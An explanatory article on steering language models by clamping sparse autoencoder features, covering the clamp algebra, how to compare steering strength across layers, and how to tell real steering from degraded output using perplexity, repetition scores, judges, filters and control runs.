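# Steering language models with sparse autoencoder features: how the effect depends on layer and strength

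## How a sparse autoencoder feature is clamped

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. It comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what those numbers represent, and researchers there use it mainly as a test. If a researcher thinks one of these quantities represents the Golden Gate Bridge, increasing it should make the model write about the bridge.

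For 24 hours in May 2024, the AI company Anthropic let the public use a version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison, in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, reports asking for names for a pet pelican and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion. Anthropic had not given the model a hidden instruction to play a bridge or trained it further.

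The experiment behind the demo appears in a longer paper. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took a single feature from the middle of the model and held it at ten times the highest value they had seen it reach on ordinary text. The model then began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. (Anthropic's announcement gives no value for the public version, so the tenfold figure belongs to the paper's experiment and perhaps not to the demo.)

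### The residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token. The vector starts out as an entry in a lookup table. It then passes through a stack of layers: 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that researchers often steer. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result back in:

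$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{output of layer } l$$

This running vector is the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) points out that a direct path leads from the input to the output, because layers only add to the stream. Whatever an experimenter adds at layer 15 is still part of the sum at layer 32, unless a layer in between adds a vector that cancels it. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

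A token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so an edit at the fifth token doesn't change the vectors of the first four. An edit at layer 15 also doesn't change the outputs of layers 1 to 14 at that token. It affects those layers only after it changes which word the model writes, because that word then becomes input to the first layer.

### What the autoencoder provides

The individual coordinates of the residual stream mean little by themselves. On the working hypothesis of this field, a model stores concepts as directions in the vector space, and it stores far more of them than the space has dimensions, by letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. It has two halves. The encoder turns a residual vector $x$ into a much longer list of activations $z$, nearly all of them zero:

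$$z(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder rebuilds the vector from the few that are not zero:

$$\hat{x}(z) = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Each entry $i$ in the list is a feature, with an activation $z_i$ that changes from token to token and a decoder direction $d_i$ that is fixed after training. The function $\sigma$ keeps activations from going negative. Templeton and colleagues used a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses a JumpReLU, which also replaces positive numbers with zero if they fall below a threshold learned separately for each feature. In what follows, every $d_i$ has length one, so a feature with activation 4 contributes a vector of length 4.

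Training penalises the SAE for reconstructing $x$ inaccurately and for using many features at once. These aims conflict, and the reconstruction is never perfect. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The remainder, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error.

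The two equations do not assign meanings to features. People or other language models label the features afterwards, usually by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly. Such a label describes the inputs a feature responds to, but doesn't establish whether the feature affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues state that a feature could respond reliably to something and still have no function.

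A quick look at the output side is possible with the logit lens, which reads an internal vector as token predictions by skipping all the remaining layers. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, apply it to decoder directions:

$$\ell(d_i) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\text{LN}(d_i)$$

Here LN is the model's final rescaling step and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ is its output matrix. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the direction would promote if it reached the output through the residual stream unchanged. For a feature at layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model, the top five tokens are all forms of "hair". For another feature, at layer 8, they are all forms of "primary". The lens ignores how the layers in between would change the vector's effect, and researchers have generally found it hard to interpret in early layers, though Arad and colleagues found features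 with coherent token lists as early as layers 0 and 1. The lens takes little compute, but it only estimates a feature's effect, which clamping measures directly.

### The clamp, step by step

The procedure of Templeton and colleagues, which Jørgensen and Hansen write out in equations, runs as follows at the chosen layer, for a feature $f$ and a clamp value $c$:

1. Encode the residual vector $x$ to get the activations $z$.
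2. Decode them, and record the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}(z)$.
3. Overwrite the one entry $z_f$ with $c$, leave every other entry as it was, and call the edited list $z'$.
4. Decode $z'$, add $e$ back, and hand the result to the next layer in place of $x$.

Most of this cancels. Writing out the last step gives

$$x' = \hat{x}(z') + e = \hat{x}(z') + x - \hat{x}(z) = x + \sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\, d_i$$

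and since $z'$ and $z$ differ only at $f$,

$$x' = x + (c - z_f)\, d_f$$

Clamping a feature adds a multiple of its decoder direction $d_f$ to the residual stream. The multiple is the clamp value minus the feature's current activation $z_f$. The decoder bias, the other features and the reconstruction error all cancel out, so an SAE with mediocre reconstruction can still produce a clean edit if $z_f$ and $d_f$ are good.

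The identity also reduces the computation needed for clamping. With a ReLU or JumpReLU, the experimenter needs only one feature's encoder weights, to compute $z_f$, and its decoder direction. This shortcut fails for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations, because whether one feature is on depends on all the others. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) note in *AxBench* that such SAEs require the whole encoder matrix.

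The clamp fixes only the feature's contribution to the decoder's sum. Encoding the edited vector $x'$ again often gives a value other than $c$ for that feature, which can look like a bug. The difference arises because the feature's encoder weights and its decoder direction are different vectors. Adding $(c - z_f)\,d_f$ changes the encoder's reading of the feature by $(c - z_f)$ times the dot product of these two vectors, which need not be one. Other features whose encoder weights overlap with $d_f$ will shift as well.

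### Clamping, adding and removing

Many papers skip the subtraction and add a fixed multiple of the direction, $x' = x + \alpha\, d_f$, which is called additive steering. Wu and colleagues use it in AxBench, a benchmark that compares SAE steering with prompting, fine-tuning and other methods. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) also uses it, to test whether AI agents can carry out SAE research by themselves. Zero-ablation is a clamp at $c = 0$.

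The table shows what each intervention does to a token, depending on how active the feature already was. Each cell gives the multiple of $d_f$ that the intervention adds, followed by the feature's resulting contribution to the decoder's sum.

| Activation before | Clamp at 10 | Additive steering by 10 | Zero-ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10, giving 10 | +10, giving 10 | 0, giving 0 |
| 4 | +6, giving 10 | +10, giving 14 | −4, giving 0 |
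| 15 | −5, giving 10 | +10, giving 25 | −15, giving 0 |

Clamping and adding are the same operation on a token where the feature is inactive. Because features are sparse, this is true of nearly every token in a prompt on an unrelated subject. The methods start to differ once steering takes effect. When a model steered with a Golden Gate Bridge feature writes about the bridge, the feature also activates on its own. Additive steering still adds its fixed amount, while clamping adds less or even lowers the activation. dlouapre, who tried to recreate the Golden Gate demo with the Eiffel Tower and Llama 3.1 8B, suggests this as one reason clamping might work better, though the evidence on which method works better differs between models.

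Setting a feature to zero (zero-ablation) tests whether the model was relying on it for a given text. If the feature was already at zero, ablating it changes nothing. Experimenters can therefore conclude very little from a null result until they have checked that the feature was active on those prompts.

A feature can also be clamped to a negative value, although the encoder never produces one. The clamp then pushes the residual stream away from $d_f$ at every token, including tokens where the feature was inactive. Templeton and colleagues tested a feature that responds to errors in computer code. When they clamped it to three times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they clamped it to minus five times the maximum and gave the model a program with a bug, the model predicted the output that the program would have produced without the bug.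 Getting opposite results from the two directions is stronger evidence for the feature's label than a single push upward, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce this reversal. These are chosen examples, and the paper has no systematic count of how often such pairs occur.

### Leaving out the reconstruction error

Some implementations stop before the end of step 4. They decode the edited activations and pass the result onward without adding $e$. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the clamp in this way. The vector that the next layer receives is then

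$$x' = x - e + (c - z_f)\, d_f$$

and the term $-e$ is there whatever the value of $c$. Even with no feature changed, the model runs on an approximation of its own activations.

This disturbance can be large. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explain at least 65% of the variance. At 65%, the error vector has a typical length of $\sqrt{0.35}$, or about 0.59, times the typical distance of an activation from its mean. The error also differs from token to token, so no constant correction removes it. When a model steered this way loses fluency or gets more questions wrong, part of the loss may come from the SAE rather than the feature. The fair baseline is therefore the same model with the SAE spliced in and no feature changed, because a comparison with the original model mixes the two effects.

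Restoring the SAE's reconstruction error can be a drawback when the aim is to remove a concept. The error contains whatever the SAE failed to capture, which may include part of the concept, so that part is restored too. This hardly matters when the aim is to increase a feature's activation, and restoring the error is the better default in that case.

Papers can describe methods as similar even when they differ in these ways. Arad and colleagues present their method as similar to that of Templeton and colleagues, but their equations show three differences. They add to the feature's activation, whereas Templeton and colleagues overwrite it. They also scale the addition by the largest activation recorded on the prompt, and they decode with no error term. The quickest way to check whether two papers used the same method is to rewrite each method as $x$ plus an added term.

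### Which tokens receive the edit

Templeton and colleagues apply the clamp on every input and at every token position. Jørgensen and Hansen do the same and state that they include the marker that opens each sequence, a token that has no text but that all later tokens can attend to. The code that dlouapre published adds its vector throughout the prompt and the reply.

Editing every token position changes both how the model processes the user's question and how it writes the answer, so a bad answer could come from either. Restricting the edit to the reply would separate the two, and dlouapre lists steering only the prompt or only the answer among the things still to try. A report of a steering experiment should name the edited positions, because the same clamp value over three hundred tokens is a much larger intervention than over the last ten.

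### Three questions for any clamp

The algebra does not determine which layer to use, how strongly to clamp the feature, or whether the resulting change is steering or damage.

Templeton and colleagues chose the middle-layer residual stream because they expected to find abstract features there and because it took less compute to work with than the alternatives. They did not compare the middle layer with other layers. A concept may have features at many depths, so another layer could also have been used. For example, dlouapre found Eiffel Tower features at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B that the SAE collection covered, from layer 3 to layer 27.

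Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features outside their natural range of activations to steer the model. They suspect this is because they changed only one feature, whereas several related features would rise together on real text. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum activation, and the value that worked varied by feature. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

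Steering can appear to succeed even when the output is nonsense. When Arad and colleagues set the "hair" feature to a moderate strength, the model wrote a readable sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. The model only repeated the word "hair" when they set the strength too high. A test that only counted mentions of hair would have scored the second text higher.

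## Measuring clamp strength so that layers can be compared

Papers on feature steering report strength in different units, so the same number can refer to very different edits. For example, if "strength 10" for the Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B is a plain coefficient, the edit adds a vector of length 10 to the residual stream. If it means ten times the feature's highest recorded activation, which is 4.77, the edit adds a vector of length 47.7. Residual vectors at that layer are about 15 long, so the first edit is shorter than the vector it changes, while the second is about three times as long.

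### Four scales

The raw coefficient is the number in the code, either $\alpha$ in additive steering or the clamp value $c$. If the decoder vector has length one and the feature is inactive, the raw coefficient is also the length of the added vector. Not every SAE has decoder vectors of length one, though. Templeton and colleagues let them take any length during training, then multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector before reporting it, so that one unit of activation always adds one unit of length. Without that correction, the same coefficient would add a vector four times as long for a feature whose decoder vector has length 2 as for one whose decoder vector has length 0.5.

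Anthropic's papers measure clamp strength in multiples of the feature's maximum observed activation. This scale describes the clamp relative to the feature, not the layer. At the same multiple, a feature with a maximum of 50 gets a push ten times as large as one with a maximum of 5. The maximum also depends on how much text the researchers searched, since a larger sample can raise it but not lower it.

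Arad and colleagues multiply their steering factor by the largest activation that any feature has at the current token. This maximum comes from the prompt itself, so finding it requires no search through a corpus. They write the equation for a single activation vector and don't say whether they recompute the maximum at each new token. They tried factors from 0.2 to 20, and up to 100 on AxBench. The scale probably adjusts in part to the layer, since an SAE needs larger activations to reconstruct longer vectors. But the feature that sets the maximum may be unrelated to the concept, and the same factor can change the activations by different amounts on two prompts.

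Relative strength divides the length of the added vector by the typical length $N_l$ of the residual stream at layer $l$. For a clamp,

$$r = \frac{|c - z_f|\,\lVert d_f \rVert}{N_l}$$

and for additive steering $\alpha$ replaces $|c - z_f|$. This is the scale to use for comparing layers, because of a step that comes before each layer's computation. The layer first rescales every token's vector to a standard size. As *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out, this rescaling discards the vector's original length. What the layer can still detect is the vector's direction, and the change in direction depends on $r$.

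If the added vector is perpendicular to the existing one, adding it at relative strength $r$ makes the combined vector $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ times as long as before. Rescaling to the original length shrinks the original content to $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ of its former size and gives the feature's direction a share of $r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. The original content keeps 89% of its size at a relative strength of 0.5, 53% at 1.6 and 30% at 3.2. At 3.2 the feature's direction has a share of 0.95, so the rescaled vector points mostly along that direction.

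### Why a fixed coefficient weakens with depth

In Llama 3.1 8B, the length of the residual stream is roughly equal to the layer index. This estimate comes only from the opening lines of *Moby Dick*, but it is good enough to show the size of the problem. A coefficient of 10 has a relative strength of about 3.3 at layer 3, 0.67 at layer 15 and 0.37 at layer 27. An experimenter who used 10 everywhere might find that steering breaks the output at early layers and hardly changes it at late ones. Both results could come from the length of the stream, even if every layer used the feature in the same way.

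The stream gets longer because layers add to it. If a layer adds an output $h$ to the vector $x$, the new squared length is

$$\lVert x + h \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + 2\,x \cdot h + \lVert h \rVert^2$$

How fast the stream's length grows depends on the middle term. If the outputs all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another, the middle term is zero and the stream's length grows with the square root of the number of outputs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) starts from this case and describes a design that divides the stream by that square root, which keeps its length about constant. Growth is faster when outputs point partly along the stream, because the middle term is then positive. *Scaling Adaptive Depth* gives approximately linear growth for the early phase of training, when outputs point in nearly the same direction as the original embedding.

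The length of the residual stream vector can also grow exponentially if later layers write outputs that grow in proportion to it. In GPT-2 XL, an older open model, the length rises by about 4.5% per layer. One proposed reason is that it is easier for a model to outweigh what earlier layers wrote with a slightly larger output than to erase it.

Researchers disagree about whether the growth is a defect. *LayerRoPE* (2026) proposes that it is part of a learned code for depth, which would let a layer's computation depend on its position in the stack. The evidence is that the learned weights in the rescaling step follow a shared trajectory from layer to layer in 16 language models. An experimenter can measure $N_l$ without settling this dispute. However, the weights stretch some coordinates and shrink others by amounts that change with depth, so a push of the same relative strength can affect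 two layers' computations differently.

Relative strength also describes an edit only at the layer where it is made. In Llama, an added vector of length 7.5 is half as long as the stream at layer 15. By layer 30 the stream is about twice as long, so the same vector is a quarter of its length, unless the layers in between have amplified or cancelled it. The relative strength of an edit at layer 27 has far fewer layers in which to fall before the output.

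### Measurements for Gemma models

Measurements for Google's Gemma 2 models do not fit a simple rule like Llama's. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports a growth factor of 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B over the layers it analyses, compared with 4.3 for GPT-2 small and 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base. It also reports average growth of 7.7% per layer for Gemma. At that rate, the residual stream would reach 1.5 times its starting length after five or six layers, so the factor of 1.5 probably doesn't cover every one of the model's 26 layers.

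Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, report much steeper growth near the end of the same model. They put the residual length at about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24, an increase by a factor of 2.5, whereas growth of 7.7% per layer would give a factor of 1.16. The last layers may behave differently from the rest, but there are also reasons, discussed below, to doubt that these two numbers are residual lengths. Neither paper gives a length for the larger Gemma-2-9B. It is safer to measure $N_l$ at the relevant layer of the model being steered than to extrapolate from another layer or model.

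A single typical length per layer is a reasonable summary. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compares seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and finds that residual lengths cluster tightly around their average, especially in models with longer vectors. However, some tokens, known as attention sinks, have unusually long vectors, and the marker that opens a sequence is often one of them. Taking the median over ordinary tokens keeps them from inflating $N_l$.

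A few coordinates with very large values that barely change from text to text can also make up most of a residual vector's length, and therefore most of $N_l$. If they accounted for 90% of the squared length, the part that varies with the text would be only about 0.32 of the total length, and a push of half a residual length would be about 1.6 times as large as that part. When such coordinates are present, it helps to also report the typical distance of residual vectors from their mean.

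### The Eiffel Tower feature at Anthropic's settings

The published examples for Claude 3 Sonnet clamp features at different multiples of their maximum activation. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10 times its maximum, the code-error feature at 3 and −5 times, and two other features at 5 times. Clamping a transport infrastructure feature at 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have, and clamping an addition feature at the same multiple made it report 3 as the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2.

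For the Eiffel Tower feature in Llama, five to ten times the maximum is about 24 to 48, or 1.6 to 3.2 times the residual length of about 15. Even three times the maximum, the smallest positive multiple among the Claude examples described here, is 14.3, or nearly one residual length. The feature worked best at about half a length and produced gibberish almost every time above a coefficient of 20, so Anthropic's multiples of five to ten would have been too strong for it.

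Whether Anthropic's clamps were really so large is impossible to tell from the multiples. Templeton and colleagues first scale the model's activations so that their average squared length is $D$, the number of coordinates in the residual stream. The typical length is then about $\sqrt{D}$, and a clamp at $m$ times the maximum $M_f$ has a relative strength of

$$r = \frac{m\,M_f}{\sqrt{D}}$$

Anthropic has not disclosed the size of the model, so $\sqrt{D}$ is unknown. Under the formula, a tenfold clamp would equal half a residual length if the feature's maximum were 5% of the typical residual length. For the Eiffel Tower feature in Llama, the maximum is 32% of the typical length.

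A maximum that small is plausible for Claude. Its SAEs have up to 34 million features, and an SAE of that size may divide a concept among many features that each contribute a small vector. If 300 perpendicular features of equal size made up a residual vector, each would have roughly 6% of its length. The share at a feature's maximum could be much larger, because fewer than 300 features are active on average and a feature's maximum is higher than its usual activation. Still, a small maximum seems the most likely explanation for why Claude stayed coherent when a feature was clamped to ten times its maximum.

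There are two other possible explanations. A larger model may tolerate a larger push, since an added vector tends to overlap less with any other given direction in a space with more dimensions. The published examples may also be unrepresentative, because the researchers chose which features to show, at settings that worked. The difference between clamping and adding probably explains little, because they are the same operation wherever the feature is inactive. Anthropic could test the small-maximum explanation by publishing $M_f/\sqrt{D}$ for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

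### Two grids for Gemma-2-9B

The problem with units is worse when two papers study the same model. Jørgensen and Hansen steer the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B with features from Gemma Scope, as do Khan and colleagues, but the ranges of strength in the two papers do not overlap.

| | Jørgensen and Hansen | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers (relative depth) | 17 and 32 (40%, 76%) | 20 and 36 (48%, 86%) |
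| Features in the SAE | about 131,000 | about 16,000 |
| Intervention | Clamp | Additive steering |
| Strengths tried | 100 to 575, in steps of 25 | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 |
| Intended effect | The reply includes a topic and remains a fluent answer | The refusal rate rises by 10 percentage points |

The smallest value in one grid is five times the largest in the other. At layer 20, the median feature in the study by Khan and colleagues needed a coefficient of only 3 to produce the intended effect. Differences between the intended effects could explain part of the gap, since making a model refuse somewhat more often may take weaker steering than making it bring up dinosaurs in an unrelated answer. But they are unlikely to explain a factor of more than 30.

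Jørgensen and Hansen's equations show that their number is the raw clamp value. Their paper gives neither the lengths of the decoder vectors nor those of the residual stream, so the clamps cannot be converted to relative strength. If half the residual stream's length were about the right strength for Gemma too, clamps of 100 to 575 would imply a stream of length 200 to 1,150, while a coefficient of 3 would imply a length of 6. The stream's length is unlikely to differ that much between layers 17 and 20 of one model.

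The units in *Look Before You Steer* are less clear. Its equation adds $\alpha$ times the decoder direction, which makes $\alpha$ a raw coefficient. But to explain why outputs broke down at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, Khan and colleagues argue that the longer residual stream there, 188 against 75 at layer 22, made the same coefficients about 2.5 times stronger. Under their equation it should make them weaker, because a coefficient of 20 is 0.27 residual lengths at layer 22 and 0.11 at layer 24.

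If the code multiplies $\alpha$ by the residual length, the added vector would be 2.5 times longer at layer 24, but so would the residual stream, and the relative strength would be the same at both layers. The explanation works only if the code multiplies $\alpha$ by something that grew faster than the residual stream, such as the largest feature activation, and if 75 and 188 are values of that quantity. This is harder to check because the paper uses $\alpha_{\max}$ both for the supposed residual length and for the largest value in the coefficient grid.

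The outputs also don't show whether the coefficients are raw or multiples of the residual length. Khan and colleagues report that text degenerates at coefficients of 10 and 20. If these are raw and the residual length is 75, the relative strengths are only 0.13 and 0.27, which are surprisingly low for text to degenerate. If they are multiples of the residual length, it is surprising that a typical feature could still produce usable refusals at a coefficient of 3.

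Decoder lengths probably don't explain the mismatch, because both papers take their SAEs from the same collection, but neither paper reports the lengths. Jørgensen and Hansen have published their code and all the steered texts. Khan and colleagues intend to release theirs after a safety review, and the line of code that adds the vector should show what $\alpha$ multiplies. For now, the two sets of numbers should be treated as if they were in different units, and neither grid should be used to choose strengths for the other method.

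### Converting and reporting strength

The table converts between the scales, assuming that the decoder direction has length one and the feature is inactive before the edit. $N$ is the typical residual length at the layer, $M$ is the feature's maximum observed activation, and $A$ is the largest activation of any feature at the current token. The last column gives the setting that adds half the typical residual length for the Eiffel Tower feature, where $N = 15$ and $M = 4.77$.

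| Scale | Length of added vector | Relative strength | Setting for half a length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | $\alpha / N$ | 7.5 |
| Multiple $m$ of the feature's maximum | $mM$ | $mM / N$ | 1.6 |
| Multiple $s$ of the largest current activation | $sA$ | $sA / N$ | $7.5 / A$ |
| Relative strength $r$ | $rN$ | $r$ | 0.5 |

A clamp adds less to a feature that is already active, so a paper that uses clamps should report both the strength for an inactive feature and the average strength added during generation.

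A steering paper should generally report the relative strength for every layer it tests, along with the raw coefficient, $N$, $M$ and the length of the decoder vector. A reader can then calculate every scale in the table except the one based on $A$, which has to come from the prompts. The paper should also state which texts and tokens it used to calculate $N$, and measure $N$ at the exact point in the layer where the edit is made. To compare layers, it should define the grid in relative strength, for instance from 0.1 to 2 at each layer, and calculate the raw coefficients from $N$.

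## Telling steering from degradation

A clamp that breaks a model can appear to have steered it as intended. For example, a researcher might clamp a feature to stop a model from refusing requests, then count the replies that contain "I cannot". If the clamp makes the model write gibberish, the count falls to zero even though the model isn't answering the requests. Similarly, a count of how often a model mentions a concept can rise because the model is repeating one word, as happened when the "hair" feature was clamped too strongly.

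To tell steering from degradation, an experiment needs measures of text quality, which show whether the output is still usable, and control runs, which show whether the change depends on the chosen feature. Text quality alone is not enough, because a mild disturbance can shift a refusal rate by several points while every sentence stays grammatical.

### Automatic measures of broken text

Perplexity is the most common automatic measure. The researcher passes the steered text through the unsteered model and records the probability $p_0$ that this model gives each token $w_t$, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens,

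$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_0(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 148 means that the tokens had a typical probability of 1 in 148. Perplexity is high for random strings of words, but it misses loops because a repeated word becomes easy to predict. Suppose a reply consists of 100 tokens that are all the same word. If the unsteered model gives the first five a probability of 0.001 and the other 95 a probability of 0.95, the perplexity is about 1.5, a score that would normally suggest fluent text.

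Perplexity also penalizes successful steering. If a steered model introduces itself as a bridge, the unsteered model will assign that reply a low probability even when it is fluent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered three small chat models and found that likelihood under the unsteered model was negatively correlated with real changes of style. Keeping only the likeliest outputs would therefore tend to discard those in which steering had worked.

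Counting repeated three-word sequences catches the loops. The usual score is the share of such sequences that are repeats:

$$\text{repetition} = 1 - \frac{\text{distinct three-word sequences}}{\text{all three-word sequences}}$$

One word written 100 times gives 98 three-word sequences, of which one is distinct, so the score is 0.99. In short answers, a score above 0.2 usually comes with visible repetition. Longer answers, recipes and lists repeat more phrases even without steering, so steered replies should be compared with unsteered replies of similar length to the same prompts. The score does not detect nonsense that doesn't repeat itself, and it can miss text that rearranges a small set of words.

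Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the standard detectors for loops and abnormal length showed 0% degeneration at some settings where lexical diversity (roughly, how varied the vocabulary is) had fallen to a third of its unsteered level. They added a diversity measure that compares each steered reply with unsteered replies to the same prompt, and rechecked every result.

One of those results concerned a feature in Qwen3-1.7B labeled "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of replies to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature removed the disclaimers, with none left at a coefficient of 1,000. At 500, roughly a third of the typical residual length on the prompt, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of the samples were fully coherent. In Gemma-2-2B, steering a similar feature at −200 replaced the disclaimer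 with a collective "we", and the text passed every coherence check. Another Qwen feature gave a curve that rose and fell in much the same way as strength increased, but it did so because the text had broken down, so the shape of the curve would not have separated these cases.

### Keyword classifiers and judges

A keyword classifier looks for fixed phrases. It takes little compute and always makes the same decision on the same text, but it does not assess the rest of the text. Khan and colleagues, who count a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot", compared their classifier with an independent judge on 160 replies. The judge labelled 80 of them refusals. The classifier found 46 of these and raised one false alarm, for a precision of 97.9% and a recall of 57.5%. It missed refusals that contained no stock phrase, such as those objecting that a request perpetuates a harmful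 stereotype.

The classifier's agreement with the judge also depended on strength, falling to 60% at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20, where many outputs were repetitive nonsense. Because half the replies at each strength were refusals, a classifier that never reported a refusal would also have scored 50%. Khan and colleagues were trying to increase refusals, so these errors probably made features look harder to steer than they were. In a study that tries to reduce refusals, the same classifier would count gibberish as success. A third category for broken output, next to refusals and answers, avoids the problem.

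A language model acting as judge can recognise a refusal that contains no stock phrase, or a reference to the Eiffel Tower that never names it. Its ratings depend on the researcher's instructions. For the Eiffel Tower feature in Llama, one judge was told to check whether the concept is present and to disregard grammar and logic, so "Eiffel Eiffel Eiffel" could earn full marks. This is a reasonable way to measure the concept as long as other ratings cover grammar and logic.

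### AxBench's three ratings

AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, asks a judge for three separate ratings of each steered reply: whether it incorporates the concept, whether it is related to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. Each rating is 0, 1 or 2. The steering score is their harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

where $c$, $i$ and $f$ are the ratings for concept, instruction and fluency. If one rating approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and $S$ approaches zero, so the score counts as zero whenever any rating is zero. The invented replies below show the difference from an ordinary average.

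| Reply to a request for a soup recipe, steered towards the Eiffel Tower | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A normal recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A fluent essay on the tower, with no soup | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| "Eiffel" repeated to the end | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A clumsy recipe with a passing mention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A good recipe with an awkward mention | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
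| A good recipe for a soup served at the tower | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

An ordinary average ranks the normal recipe above the clumsy one. If most steered replies were clumsy, a researcher who picked the strength with the best average would choose no steering. The harmonic mean prevents this, but it gives the same score of zero to a clamp that is too weak and to one so strong that it ruins the model's output. Researchers should therefore report the three ratings alongside the combined score.

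AxBench scores each reply by the harmonic mean of its concept, instruction and fluency ratings, before any averaging across replies. Averaging the ratings first can hide failure. If half the replies are normal recipes (0, 2, 2) and half are loops (2, 0, 0), the average ratings are 1, 1 and 1, whose harmonic mean is 1, although every reply scored zero. For the Eiffel Tower feature in Llama at its best strength, the average ratings were about 0.75 for concept, 1.5 for instruction and 1.0 for fluency. Their harmonic mean is 1.0, but the average score per reply was only about 0.45.

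Scores on single replies are also coarse, with only five possible values (0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2). If a researcher tries many strengths and reports the best score, that score will partly reflect luck. Wu and colleagues deal with this by sampling ten instructions for each concept, choosing the strength on five of them and reporting the score on the other five. The noise averages out across 500 concepts. Five replies are too few to conclude much about a single feature, so a study of one feature needs a far larger test set.

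### Coherence filters

Many experimenters remove broken outputs before they measure the behaviour. Khan and colleagues discard an output if it has fewer than five tokens, if one token repeats more than 15 times in a row, or if its perplexity under the unsteered model exceeds $e^5$ (about 148). At layer 20 these rules removed about 24% of the outputs, and the refusal rates were calculated from the rest.

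The filter keeps gibberish out of the count, but the resulting rate describes only the outputs that pass. In a hypothetical example, a clamped model produces 100 outputs and the filter discards 60 as broken. If 20 of the remaining 40 show the behaviour, the rate is 50% among the outputs that pass and 20% among all outputs.

Suppose the unsteered model showed the behaviour on 20 of the same 100 prompts. The filtered rate would then rise from 20% to 50%, even though the clamp had not added a single case. This could easily happen with refusals, which are often short and formulaic and so may survive a disturbance that ruins longer answers. If the clamp leaves all 20 refusals intact and breaks 60 of the 80 answers, refusals make up 20 of the 40 outputs left after filtering.

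By the same arithmetic, a filter that removes 24% of outputs can multiply the measured refusal rate by at most 1.32, which happens if none of the discarded outputs are refusals. A rate of about 32% would then rise by 10 percentage points with no new refusals, which is the minimum change that Khan and colleagues require to call a feature steerable. The real bias is probably smaller, and the filter could instead lower the measured rate, since it discards replies with fewer than five tokens, such as "I cannot."

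Filtering out broken outputs causes more trouble when researchers compare strengths or layers, because the share discarded differs between them. If a clamp breaks 10% of outputs at one layer and 60% at another, the remaining outputs at each layer come from different mixtures of prompts. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by reporting what share of all outputs are broken and what share show the behaviour. The rate among the remaining outputs is still a useful extra figure if outputs from the unsteered model and the controls went through the same filter.

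### Empty runs and random directions

The simplest control is a run with the SAE in place and no feature changed. If the code leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, this run is also the baseline for steered runs. If the code adds the error back, the run should match the original model up to rounding, and any larger difference points to a bug.

The next control adds a random vector at the same layer and tokens, scaled to the length that the clamp adds. A clamp adds less where the feature is already active, so an exact control matches the added length at each token. If random vectors change the behaviour about as much as the feature does, the change probably has little to do with the feature's meaning.

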